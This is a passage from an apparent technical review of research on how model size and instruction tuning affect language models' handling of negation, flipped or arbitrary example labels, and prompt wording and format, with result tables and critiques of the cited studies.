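where $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are the model's $k$ likeliest next words, $c_i$ is the probability of each, and the bracket equals 1 for a listed word and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

The hit rate, where lower is better, stayed below 0.15 at every size but rose as the models grew, and the smallest GPT-Neo did best. It rose sharply for every model when the prompt stated the positive fact first ("An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of"), because the models tended to repeat the word they had just read. Replacing "expectorant" with a blank did not stop this, which suggests copying more than knowledge about expectorants.

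Larger models did not necessarily understand "not" less well. The measure counts only listed words as errors, so a nonsensical completion can score as well as a sensible one. A tiny model that never learned what ibuprofen is will seldom call it a painkiller, with or without "not". Truong and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their antonym test, where the 6-billion-parameter model offered "epiphany" as an antonym of "finale". The word was not on the list, so it did not count as an error.

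They also used three NLI collections. NegNLI has 4,500 items from SNLI, MNLI and RTE with "not" added to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. In the 258 items of NaN-NLI, the negation covers only part of the sentence. For example, "Not all people have had the opportunities you have had" entails "Some people have not had the opportunities you have had." The 200 items of MoNLI test how negation reverses inferences between specific and general words. Owning a dog entails owning a mammal, but "The man does not own a dog" does not entail "The man does not own a mammal."

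Accuracy on these tests hardly changed with model size and was generally no better than guessing. This is weak evidence about negation in particular, since small base models also tend to fail ordinary zero-shot NLI. Ten examples made no clear difference on MoNLI either, except for a gain at 2.7 billion parameters that disappeared at 6 billion.

### The comparison with GPT-3

Truong and colleagues then tested two much larger OpenAI models and the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. The "negation prompt" in the table adds a sentence telling the model that the question requires reasoning about negation. All scores are zero-shot accuracy in percent.

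| Test | Guessing | GPT-Neo 6B | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003, negation prompt | Flan-T5, negation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-neg | 33.3 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 47.7 |
| MNLI-neg | 33.3 | 27.5 | 35.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 | 35.4 |
| RTE-neg | 50.0 | 21.1 | 52.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| NaN-NLI | 33.3 | 29.8 | 46.9 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 37.6 |
| MoNLI | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |

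Text-davinci-003 beat text-davinci-001 by 18 to 37 points on four of the five sets. It did slightly worse on negated facts, where a lower hit rate is better, scoring 0.195 against text-davinci-001's 0.172. The 6-billion-parameter model scored 0.083.

The paper treats text-davinci-001 as base GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 as its tuned version, but they are not the same model before and after tuning. OpenAI had already fine-tuned text-davinci-001 on demonstrations. Text-davinci-003 descends from code-davinci-002, so its pretraining differed too, and it also went through preference training. Any of these differences could have raised its scores. The comparison could also understate the effect of tuning, because text-davinci-001 had already had some. OpenAI published too little about either model to settle this. The comparison should have included code-davinci-002, which did at least as well as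 text-davinci-003 on HANS.

The evidence about scale has the same flaw. Accuracy rose on four of the five sets between the 6-billion-parameter model and text-davinci-001, but those models differ in tuning as well as size. Some scores are also below chance, so part of any improvement may come from using the answer labels properly. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's undisclosed tuning data may have contained similar tasks.

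With 200 items, the 7-point drop on MoNLI is only about 1.4 standard errors. The 40% accuracy with the negation prompt is nearly three standard errors below guessing, which suggests a systematic mistake. Truong and colleagues think the model knows that a dog is a mammal but applies the rule for positive sentences to negative ones. ChatGPT, a later model, gave this reasoning for one of its wrong answers.

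They also write that Flan-T5 beat GPT-3 on most of the NLI tasks despite being about 16 times smaller, but in their figures it led only on SNLI-neg and RTE-neg, was level on MNLI-neg, and trailed on NaN-NLI and MoNLI. Flan-T5 had the negation prompt, while text-davinci-001 had the default one. The negation prompt helped text-davinci-003 on four sets, though the researchers saw no such benefit in other models. The two sets on which Flan-T5 led come from SNLI and RTE, both of which are in FLAN's tuning collection. MNLI is too, so exposure to the original dataset evidently wasn't enough by itself to put Flan-T5 ahead. The comparison also leaves out T5, Flan-T5's base model.

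### Why accuracy can fall and then rise with size

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winner was NeQA, a set of negated questions with two possible answers. For example, "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of" offers "speed" and "force", and the right choice is "speed". Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested four model families on NeQA and found that whether accuracy rose or fell with model size depended on the prompt. Accuracy fell with size in three of the families when the prompt had no examples, but rose in all four when it included solved examples that spelled out the reasoning. GPT-3's accuracy fell with size given a plain prompt, fell and then rose given a hint, and rose given solved examples.

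Their explanation is that NeQA combines two skills, answering the original question and noticing the negation. A simplified version shows how this works. Let $q$ be the share of original questions that a model answers correctly and $u$ the chance that it switches its answer when the question contains "not". If the two are independent, accuracy on the negated questions is

$$A = qu + (1-q)(1-u) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(u-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

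If a model takes "not" into account only 10% of the time ($u = 0.1$), raising its accuracy on the underlying facts ($q$) from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers its accuracy on negated items ($A$) from 42% to 18%. If $u$ then rises to 0.9, $A$ rises to 82%. Better knowledge therefore lowers accuracy on negated items while the model usually ignores the negation, which could explain why larger GPT-Neo models did worse on negated facts.

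Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the original questions separately from the ability to tell original from negated questions. The first rose steadily with model size, while the second stayed low and then climbed quickly. The climb came at a smaller size with a stronger prompt, and also in OpenAI's tuned "text" series, whose accuracy on negated questions fell and then rose with size, while GPT-3's fell. On this account, tuning lets a smaller model do what otherwise takes a larger one. But the "text" models differ in pretraining and tuning, so the later rise may not come from size. The results also rest on just 100 questions, drawn from those whose original versions clearly became easier with size, which makes the fall steeper than it would be on typical questions.

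Other tasks from the contest changed direction too. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of eleven tasks began to rise once the models were large enough. Adding one solved example to the prompt made every falling curve U-shaped or flat. Truong and colleagues also cite a finding that the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM reduced the downward trend on several benchmarks.

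*Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest's paper, describes U-shaped curves as plausible for tasks with a distractor, meaning an easier task that resembles the intended one. In NeQA, the distractor would be answering the question without its "not". The paper treats a reversal that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 with caution, because it is unclear whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as its predecessors. Accuracy can also rise with model size and then fall, as it did on a test of resistance to instructions planted in the input.

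### Base and tuned models since 2025

*Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) provides the kind of comparison that the GPT-3 results lack. It tests base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at two sizes, though the tuned versions also had preference training. For each of 1,002 sentences, a model had to pick the full negation over three alternatives: a paraphrase, a contradiction without negation, and a "local" negation that covers only part of the sentence. The last column gives zero-shot accuracy after further training on 3,772 pairs of sentences and their negations.

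| Model | No examples | Five examples | After training on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B (base) | 49.5% | 60.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B (tuned) | 66.7% | 75.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 49.9% | 62.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (tuned) | 54.5% | 70.0% | 78.3% |

Instruction tuning helped at both sizes. Even with five examples in the prompt, it added 16 points to the smaller model and 8 to the larger. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters added at most about 2 points to the base model, and the larger tuned model did worse than the smaller tuned model. These results support Truong and colleagues' conclusion over a narrow range of sizes. After training on negation, however, the larger base model scored higher than all the others, so it could learn more than its low score with a prompt suggested.

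Tuning may help partly because tuned models follow the prompt better, and the prompt gave rules such as negating "A and B" as "not A or not B". The base models usually chose a negated sentence. Of the errors that the 7-billion-parameter base model made without examples, only 4% were paraphrases, while 66% were local negations, which negate only part of the sentence. Errors were most common on sentences joined by "and" or "or". For example, a local negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting".

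A Korean version of the test shows that the answer format can change the apparent effect of tuning. Jung, So and colleagues (2026), in *Thunder-KoNUBench*, tested 47 models, sometimes ranking full sentences by probability and sometimes having the model choose a letter. Tuning generally raised accuracy with letters, but with full sentences it often lowered the accuracy of models not developed for Korean. Jung and colleagues suspect that tuning trains these models too heavily on lettered choices at the expense of less common languages. The format alone can matter as much as tuning does. For example, the base version of Qwen3 8B scored 56.3% with full sentences and 85.4% with letters.

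Larger models did better in both formats, although performance plateaued or dipped between about 8 and 12 billion parameters. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that larger models may handle negation better, using paired NLI items in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian. The flat and falling curves reported in 2023 therefore seem specific to small or early models. For Brazilian Portuguese, *NegNLI-BR* compares base and tuned models and reports that many recent models, including small ones, handle negated NLI well. Tuning generally strengthened the effect of negation on the models' internal representations.

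### Negation in current models

The best models score close to the maximum on multiple-choice questions. In the Korean test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 98.1%, about the same as the 97.6% average of ten people who each answered 50 of the questions. But choosing a correctly negated sentence is easier than using negation to answer a question. When Jung and colleagues negated the yes-or-no questions in a Korean reading test, average accuracy fell from 67.2% to 53.7%, close to chance.

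Base models still often complete negated sentences wrongly. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six base models of around 7 billion parameters each on 648 pairs such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right word in 92 to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45 to 58% of the negative ones. In at least 95% of pairs, the negation shifted the probabilities towards the right word, but not always far enough for the model to prefer it.

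When Zhou and colleagues switched off attention in the later layers, accuracy on the negative sentences rose to between 64 and 69%. These are the best results across all the layers tried, so they are somewhat optimistic, but they suggest that later processing was overriding a correct signal. In OLMo 2, accuracy on negative sentences fell early in pretraining and then partly recovered, much like the U-shaped curves for model size. The study deliberately left out tuned models, so it doesn't show whether tuning weakens the override.

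Tuning has not removed the weakness, however. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight tuned models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted only cases where the model had answered the original question correctly, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the failures. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim had also found models that knew the positive answer but still got the negated question wrong.

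In Yoon and colleagues' tests, the models repeated the original answer to the negated question in 37 to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Among the three sizes of Google's tuned Gemma 3, the rate fell from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion, so scale helped there too. The study didn't include base versions of the models. Some of these failures may also be due to the questions, since a person who took "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a typing error would also answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but that doesn't show how people would answer them.

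*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether it is negated with a prefix, as in "unlikely", or with "not".

Extra training can make a model repeat its answer less often without teaching it to use the negation. After Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on negated questions in the ordinary way, it changed its answer far more often, but largely by switching to one of a few stock alternatives. When the stock alternative was itself the answer to avoid, the model changed its answer in only 19% of cases, down from 34% before the training.

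## Tests with flipped and arbitrary labels

Instruction tuning may strengthen what a model already associates with its answer words, which could be why Flan-PaLM gave more "entailment" answers on HANS than its base model. Researchers can test these associations, often called priors, by giving the examples in a prompt the wrong labels. The model then has to either follow the examples or use the words in their usual sense.

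### One prompt with three sets of labels

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, built prompts from ordinary classification datasets. For film reviews, a standard prompt held 32 labeled reviews, 16 of each kind, and then one review without a label. Here is a shortened version with invented reviews:

| Review | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
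|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, funny film." | positive | negative | bar |
| "Two hours of boredom." | negative | positive | foo |
| "I loved every minute." (to be labeled) | positive | negative | bar |

The last row gives the answer that the examples imply. With flipped labels, a model that relies on the usual meaning of the words will answer "positive" instead. "Foo" and "bar" have no usual meaning in this task, so a model can only learn which one is correct from the examples.

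Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in the prompt but scored the answers against the true ones. On a task with two labels, accuracy below 50% therefore means that the model is mostly following the flipped examples. Suppose a model has accuracy $a$ with ordinary examples, and flipped examples make it reverse its usual answer on a share $f$ of items, whether or not that answer was right. Its accuracy is then

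$$A = a(1-f) + (1-a)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{a-A}{2a-1}.$$

### Size and flipped labels

The study tested GPT-3 models with about 350 million to 175 billion parameters, OpenAI's InstructGPT and Codex models, whose sizes are undisclosed, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The PaLM models best isolate the effect of size because they share their training data and procedure. When every label in the examples was flipped, small models' accuracy fell only a little and often stayed above 50%. Larger models followed the flipped labels, and PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%.

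Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale. But no GPT-3 model fell clearly below 50% accuracy, not even the one with 175 billion parameters, so they classed all the GPT-3 models as "small". That makes the conclusion partly circular, and something besides the number of parameters must matter too.

Arbitrary labels were easier than flipped ones, especially for medium-sized models. On film reviews, text-curie-001 scored 74 points higher with "foo" and "bar" than with flipped labels. Evidently models can learn what an arbitrary label means at a much smaller scale than they need to reverse the meaning of a familiar one.

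In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the prompt. The models partly learned the flipped labels, and the small ones also changed their predictions. But the learning leveled off, and even with a full prompt the models were less certain of flipped labels than of ordinary ones. Telling the models about the flip helped at first but later made no difference.

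### What instruction tuning changed

Jerry Wei and colleagues also compared each PaLM model with its Flan-PaLM version. Tuning helped with arbitrary labels, especially for the 8-billion-parameter model, which gained the most, 9.6 points on average, and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter base model. The effect varied a lot by task, from a gain of 28 points on film reviews to a loss of 23 on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

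With flipped labels, by contrast, every Flan-PaLM model followed the examples less than its base model did on every dataset. None fell below 50% accuracy, even when every label in the prompt was flipped. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves learning from examples but strengthens reliance on prior knowledge even more.

This result may be specific to tuning on multitask instruction data. Of the models reported, text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels most closely, with its accuracy falling from 90.3% to 22.5%. By the formula above, it reversed about 84% of its answers. It is also a tuned model, but its tuning used a different kind of data from Flan-PaLM's. Its base model might have followed the examples even more closely, but tuning doesn't always remove the ability to follow flipped labels.

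### Symbol tuning

If instruction tuning strengthens a model's priors because its labels always describe the classes they stand for, then training on arbitrary labels should weaken those priors. Jerry Wei, Le Hou and colleagues (2023) tried this on Flan-PaLM in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They removed the instructions from 22 datasets and replaced the labels with random numbers, strings of letters or unrelated words, drawn from about 30,000 symbols. The model could work out what the symbols stood for only from the solved examples in the prompts.

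They then tested the models on datasets that neither round of tuning had included. They flipped the labels of both the examples and the test items, so in the table below a high score means the model followed the flipped labels, and guessing gives 50%.

| Flan-PaLM model | Before | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 26.5% | 26.3% | 53.0% |
| 62B | 23.8% | 24.2% | 57.5% |
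| 62B, longer pretraining | 27.3% | 26.5% | 62.3% |
| 540B | 20.7% | 19.2% | 54.7% |

The low scores before symbol tuning show that Flan-PaLM also resisted flipped labels on unfamiliar datasets. The earlier result left this open, because the model's instruction data probably included some of the datasets used there, and it might have resisted the flip only because it had learned their correct labels. The middle column shows that extra training of the ordinary kind did not raise the scores.

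Symbol tuning brought the models back to about the level of base PaLM or slightly above, which is still close to guessing. A model that had stopped relying on the labels' usual meanings without learning the reversed ones would also score 50%, but the symbol-tuned models did much better than that on some datasets, so they had learned some reversals.

The choice of symbols affected performance on flipped labels. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% when the researchers used only numbers as labels and 54.8% when they used only words. On arbitrary labels without instructions, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 53.5% and 54.9%. So learning from examples and setting aside a word's meaning seem to be separate abilities, and the model needed practice with real words to acquire the second.

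Symbol tuning slightly raised the larger models' accuracy with ordinary labels, but the smallest model lost 6 to 7 points, perhaps because it had started treating every label as arbitrary. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a related benefit from fine-tuning on prompts that contained examples. On a task about following directions with flipped labels, this did much better than prompting alone, which did badly.

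### Small models in 2025

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they cannot learn a reversed label mapping from a few examples. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model on every task. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label at once. Those labels always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model, including one that followed the flipped labels perfectly.

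The accuracy figures are more useful, and they include a checkpoint pair, Llama 3.1 8B and its tuned version. Each cell gives two accuracies against the true labels, the first with eight correctly labeled examples and the second with eight examples whose labels are flipped.

| Dataset | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.9%, 37.4% | 92.5%, 47.4% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.2%, 41.1% | 93.7%, 48.4% |
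| ETHOS (hate speech) | 75.2%, 34.6% | 66.8%, 53.7% |
| Quora pairs (paraphrase) | 77.3%, 60.1% | 78.4%, 71.6% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 71.1%, 54.4% | 64.6%, 44.7% |
| AG News (topics) | 87.9%, 38.0% | 85.6%, 43.9% |
| SNLI | 70.4%, 54.8% | 74.8%, 53.9% |
| MNLI | 71.3%, 57.4% | 77.6%, 58.9% |

On SST-2, the formula implies that the base model reversed about 65% of its answers and the tuned model about 53%. Both had partly learned the flip, so "cannot" is too strong. The base model's accuracy was also still dropping as examples were added, from 66.4% with four to 37.4% with eight. Jerry Wei and colleagues used 32 examples with PaLM. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) likewise found that models with just over a billion parameters can learn flipped labels on some tasks.

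As in the 2023 results, small models in Krishna Kumar's data have difficulty with flipped labels, and tuning usually makes a model less likely to follow them. Accuracy fell further for the base model than for the tuned model on five of the eight datasets, and further for the tuned model on MRPC and both NLI datasets.

Newer pairs of base and tuned models show a similar loss on tasks without flipped labels. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on tasks where a model must adapt to the examples, such as predicting how a particular person will answer a survey. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On tests of general ability, it lowered accuracy in 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. They suggest strong priors as one possible cause but did not test this. In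 *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that scaling back the effect of instruction tuning improved few-shot accuracy on classic language tasks but made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

### Whether a stronger prior explains the "entailment" answers

Tuning on MNLI and similar data could have strengthened the model's tendency to answer "yes" when the premise and hypothesis share words. In every HANS item, all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, so a stronger tendency would produce more "yes" answers on both halves of the test. Flan-PaLM differed from PaLM in roughly this way.

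This explanation is still a conjecture. Neither the comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM on flipped labels nor the flipped-label test of symbol tuning included an NLI task. The PaLM comparison left out RTE, the only NLI dataset in the study, because its prompts were too long for PaLM. Llama 3.1 8B is the only pair with NLI results, and they point the other way. They are weak evidence because Krishna Kumar rotated NLI's three labels rather than swapping them, and a drop in accuracy could reflect confusion as easily as following the examples.

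Flipped-label tests measure how firmly a model connects each label with its usual meaning, which is slightly different from a preference for one answer. A model that labeled every review "positive" would score 50% on a balanced test whether or not the labels were flipped. These results apply to HANS only if the meaning a model has learned for "entailment" includes word overlap.

Some evidence suggests that NLI labels are hard to redefine. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) instructed tuned models to swap the labels, without giving them examples. ChatGPT and GPT-4 managed this on film reviews, where accuracy rose by 1 point and fell by 5, respectively. On SICK, an NLI dataset, accuracy fell by 96 and 99 points, so they must have kept giving the usual labels almost every time. Li and colleagues suspect that NLI needs more reasoning,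 which leaves less room for the extra step of swapping the labels, and asking the models to reason first did help. They tested no base models, so tuning may not be the cause. The HANS prompt given to Flan-PaLM was also a yes-or-no question, so any association there would have to involve "yes" rather than "entailment".

Training can make a model less able to go against its usual answer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favor one side of a cultural question, such as individualism over collectivism, and tested them as training went on. The models became steadily worse at arguing the other side when told to. In most failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction. The experiment demonstrates the general effect under controlled conditions, but it used values instead of labels, and its training data was far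 more one-sided than FLAN's.

A rival explanation is that tuned models rely less on the prompt. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few instructions in three tuning datasets depend on their accompanying context, so a model may learn to rely less on that context. This explanation fits Flan-PaLM poorly, since a model that neglected the examples in its prompt should not have improved on tests with arbitrary labels.

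To settle this, an experimenter could tune two copies of one base model on the same instruction data, keeping the ordinary labels for one copy and replacing them with random words for the other. The experimenter would then test all three models on HANS, first with "yes" and "no" as the answers and then with "foo" and "bar". If the cause is a stronger prior on the answer words, only the copy with ordinary labels should answer "yes" more often than the base model, and the difference should disappear with "foo" and "bar". If both copies favor entailment under both sets of labels, they have learned the overlap heuristic itself. The base model would have to be capable, because when Jerry Wei and colleagues tested PaLM on RTE with arbitrary labels, the models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than guessing, and only the largest model succeeded.

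### When ignoring the examples is better

Following flipped labels is a strength when the user has deliberately redefined "positive". If the labels are flipped by mistake, the user still wants the right answer, and Flan-PaLM is the more robust model in that case.

Random labels resemble careless labeling more closely than flipped labels do, and the tuned models were again sometimes less affected. When Kossen and colleagues randomized the labels of film reviews, the average log probability of the right answer fell by 0.34 for Falcon 40B and by 0.25 for its tuned version.

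*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that tuned models in three families were more likely than their base versions to reject a false claim in a prompt and answer from what they had learned in training. The difference appeared only with short claims that had no supporting evidence, so whether tuning protects against a falsehood depends on how it is presented.

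## Tests that change the wording or format of the prompt

A robust model should give the same answer however someone words or formats the prompt. Studies seem to disagree about whether instruction tuning helps with this. Weber and colleagues found Alpaca more consistent than LLaMA across templates, while other researchers describe tuned models as brittle. Part of the disagreement comes from conflating separate claims, since tuning can make models less sensitive to the prompt on average and still leave them very sensitive. It can also make a model depend on the particular wordings in its instruction data.

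### FormatSpread

Sclar and colleagues studied changes to a prompt's layout that leave every word in place. Their tool, FormatSpread, starts from a grammar that defines which formats count as equivalent. A format is a series of fields, each with a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon) and a slot for text. The tool can change the separators, spacing, capitalization of descriptors and numbering of options, so "Passage: ... Answer: ..." can become "PASSAGE - ... ANSWER - ...". Further rules exclude unnatural layouts. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match.

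The tool then samples a number of these formats and searches for the best and the worst. Testing every format on every item would cost too much, so it uses Thompson sampling, a method for finding the best of many options with a limited number of trials. If a model has answered $N_i$ items in format $i$ and got $S_i$ of them right, the tool draws a random guess at that format's accuracy,

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_i + S_i,\; \beta_i + N_i - S_i),$$

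where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ encode a rough starting estimate. The guesses vary less as $N_i$ grows. The tool tests the format with the highest guess on another batch of items, updates the counts and repeats. Halfway through its budget, it switches to the lowest guess to find the worst format. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers, this came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the trials equally among the formats came within 4.

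For their main results, the researchers tested just 10 random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept the solved examples and their order fixed, so only the format could change the score. The median spread in scores across formats was 7.5 points, and on several tasks the spread exceeded 70 points.

These figures understate the full range. On about 17% of tasks, going from 10 to 20 formats should widen the spread by at least 5 points. With 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 base model and 6.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a tuned model, but GPT-3.5's largest spread was 56 points. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute GPT-3.5's smaller median to tuning.

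The study includes one checkpoint pair, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. Performance still varied substantially across formats after tuning, as it did in larger models and when prompts contained five solved examples instead of one. Tuning also changed which formats worked best. When one format beat another in the base model, it also did so in the tuned model only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between the LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the same measure was 57%.

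Changing the prompt format can also reverse the ranking of two models. In 76% of the reversals between LLaMA-2 13B and 70B, the lead under one format and the opposite lead under the other were both statistically significant on 1,000 items. A larger test set would not prevent such reversals, because it reduces sampling error but not the effect of the format.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

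Sclar and colleagues got their median of 7.5 points by ranking the allowed answers. When they instead compared the model's generated text with the correct answer, the median was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Invalid answers may explain some of the increase. For both Falcon models, the correlation between accuracy and the share of valid answers was above 0.93.

In one task, the model must identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage involves. When the researchers scored it by ranking the answers, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. When they scored it by matching generated text, the same change lowered accuracy from 61% to 33%. The scoring method can therefore affect which format appears better, as well as how much the format appears to matter.

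Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, found that changing only the labels of the answer options had a very large effect on accuracy under a strict scoring rule. They tested 20 tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The prompt told the model to respond with just the label, and any other response counted as wrong. Average accuracy was 63% with ordinary numbers, 42% with letters and 33% with Roman numerals. Llama 3.1 70B scored 81% with numbers and 8% with Roman numerals.

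Most of that gap probably has little to do with knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, only 11% of the same model's responses to the Roman-numeral questions were valid labels. Many models wrote ordinary numbers regardless of the instruction. If these are counted as valid, 13 models instead of 7 gave a valid label more than 80% of the time. A model that writes "2" instead of "II" has failed to follow the instruction, but it may still have picked the right answer. Lim and Lim also compressed the models to run on one graphics card, which may have made some of them less reliable.

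In *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023) found that Flan-T5 made a similar mistake. It failed even when the prompt included the correct answer, as in "The answer is 0." The larger version tended to write an answer in words where the scoring required a number.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid answer matching often fails when a response departs from the expected format. It instead tries 12 templates and has another language model judge whether each response means the same as the correct answer. But judges are also sensitive to prompts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent judging prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing the better of two responses leaves more room for disagreement than checking one against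 a known answer.

Scoring can therefore explain much of the most extreme sensitivity, but not all of it, since a median spread of 7.5 points remains when every answer is valid by construction.

### A narrow spread at chance accuracy

A model that can't do a task may look very stable across prompts. To test whether T0 was more robust to wording than GPT-3, Webson and colleagues, who built T0, ran GPT-3 on RTE with the same ten prompts they had used for T0. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt that matched the one in the GPT-3 paper and close to chance with the other nine. The median was 52.96%, and the interquartile range was only 1.28 points.

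GPT-3 was extremely robust when measured only by the interquartile range, but a model that gave every item the same answer would seem just as robust. The interquartile range also leaves out the one prompt that worked, which scored 5.8 points above the median. The best and worst prompts must therefore differ by at least 5.8 points.

Webson and colleagues reasonably concluded that T0 could be more robust than GPT-3, even though GPT-3's scores hardly varied. When they added more datasets to T0's training, its interquartile range on tests such as ANLI sometimes grew, because scores improved with some prompts but stayed low with others.

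One way to avoid this problem is to report accuracy with the worst prompt, which is low both for a model that always guesses and for one that fails with some prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites such a result for Llama 2 70B Chat, a large tuned model. Its accuracy was 9.4% with the worst prompt, about 45 points lower than with the best.

### Base and tuned models compared since 2025

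*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 50 open models from six families, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. Almost all the tuned models were less sensitive to prompt changes than their base models, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series.

Their measure looks at how words in a question combine to affect the answer. Let $p$ be the probability of the right answer and $v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The researchers hide some of the words and recalculate $v$. For two words $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

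$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is the effect of having both words present, beyond what each contributes alone. Larger sets of words follow the same pattern. If changing the template turns an interaction $I$ into $I'$, the relative change is

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}.$$

This value is 0 when nothing changes and 2 when the effect reverses direction. The sensitivity score averages it over the interactions that matter most.

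One question in the study asks which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made the model switch from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In general, interactions among many words were the least stable, and neither tuning nor scale helped them much. Most of the improvement was in simple interactions, which were already the most stable.

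The remaining sensitivity is large on this scale. Even the least sensitive of the 50 models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27 out of 2. A single interaction would score that much if it shrank to less than a quarter of its original size. Interactions often changed even when the answer didn't, so the score includes instability that a user wouldn't see. But models with lower scores also gave the same answer across templates more often.

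The main tests made small format changes to multiple-choice questions, but the pattern also held when the researchers used open-ended tasks and paraphrased or reordered the instructions. Solved examples also helped, and the first one usually gave most of the benefit. None of the 50 models was a closed commercial model, so the results don't cover the strongest systems of 2026.

Lim and Lim found weaker evidence that tuning reduces sensitivity to format. They compared five base models with their tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, with zero and three solved examples. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons, but it narrowed the range of accuracy across the three kinds of label in only five. The table gives the change in that range, in points. A negative number means the tuned model was less sensitive.

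| Pair | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | +4.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen 14B | −25.6 | −26.3 |
| Llama 8B | +6.1 | −10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −6.8 | −1.1 |

The range can widen because a model improves on one format and still fails on the others. Without examples in the prompt, tuning raised Qwen 1.5B's accuracy with ordinary numbers by almost 5 points, but its accuracy with letters and Roman numerals stayed below 5%.

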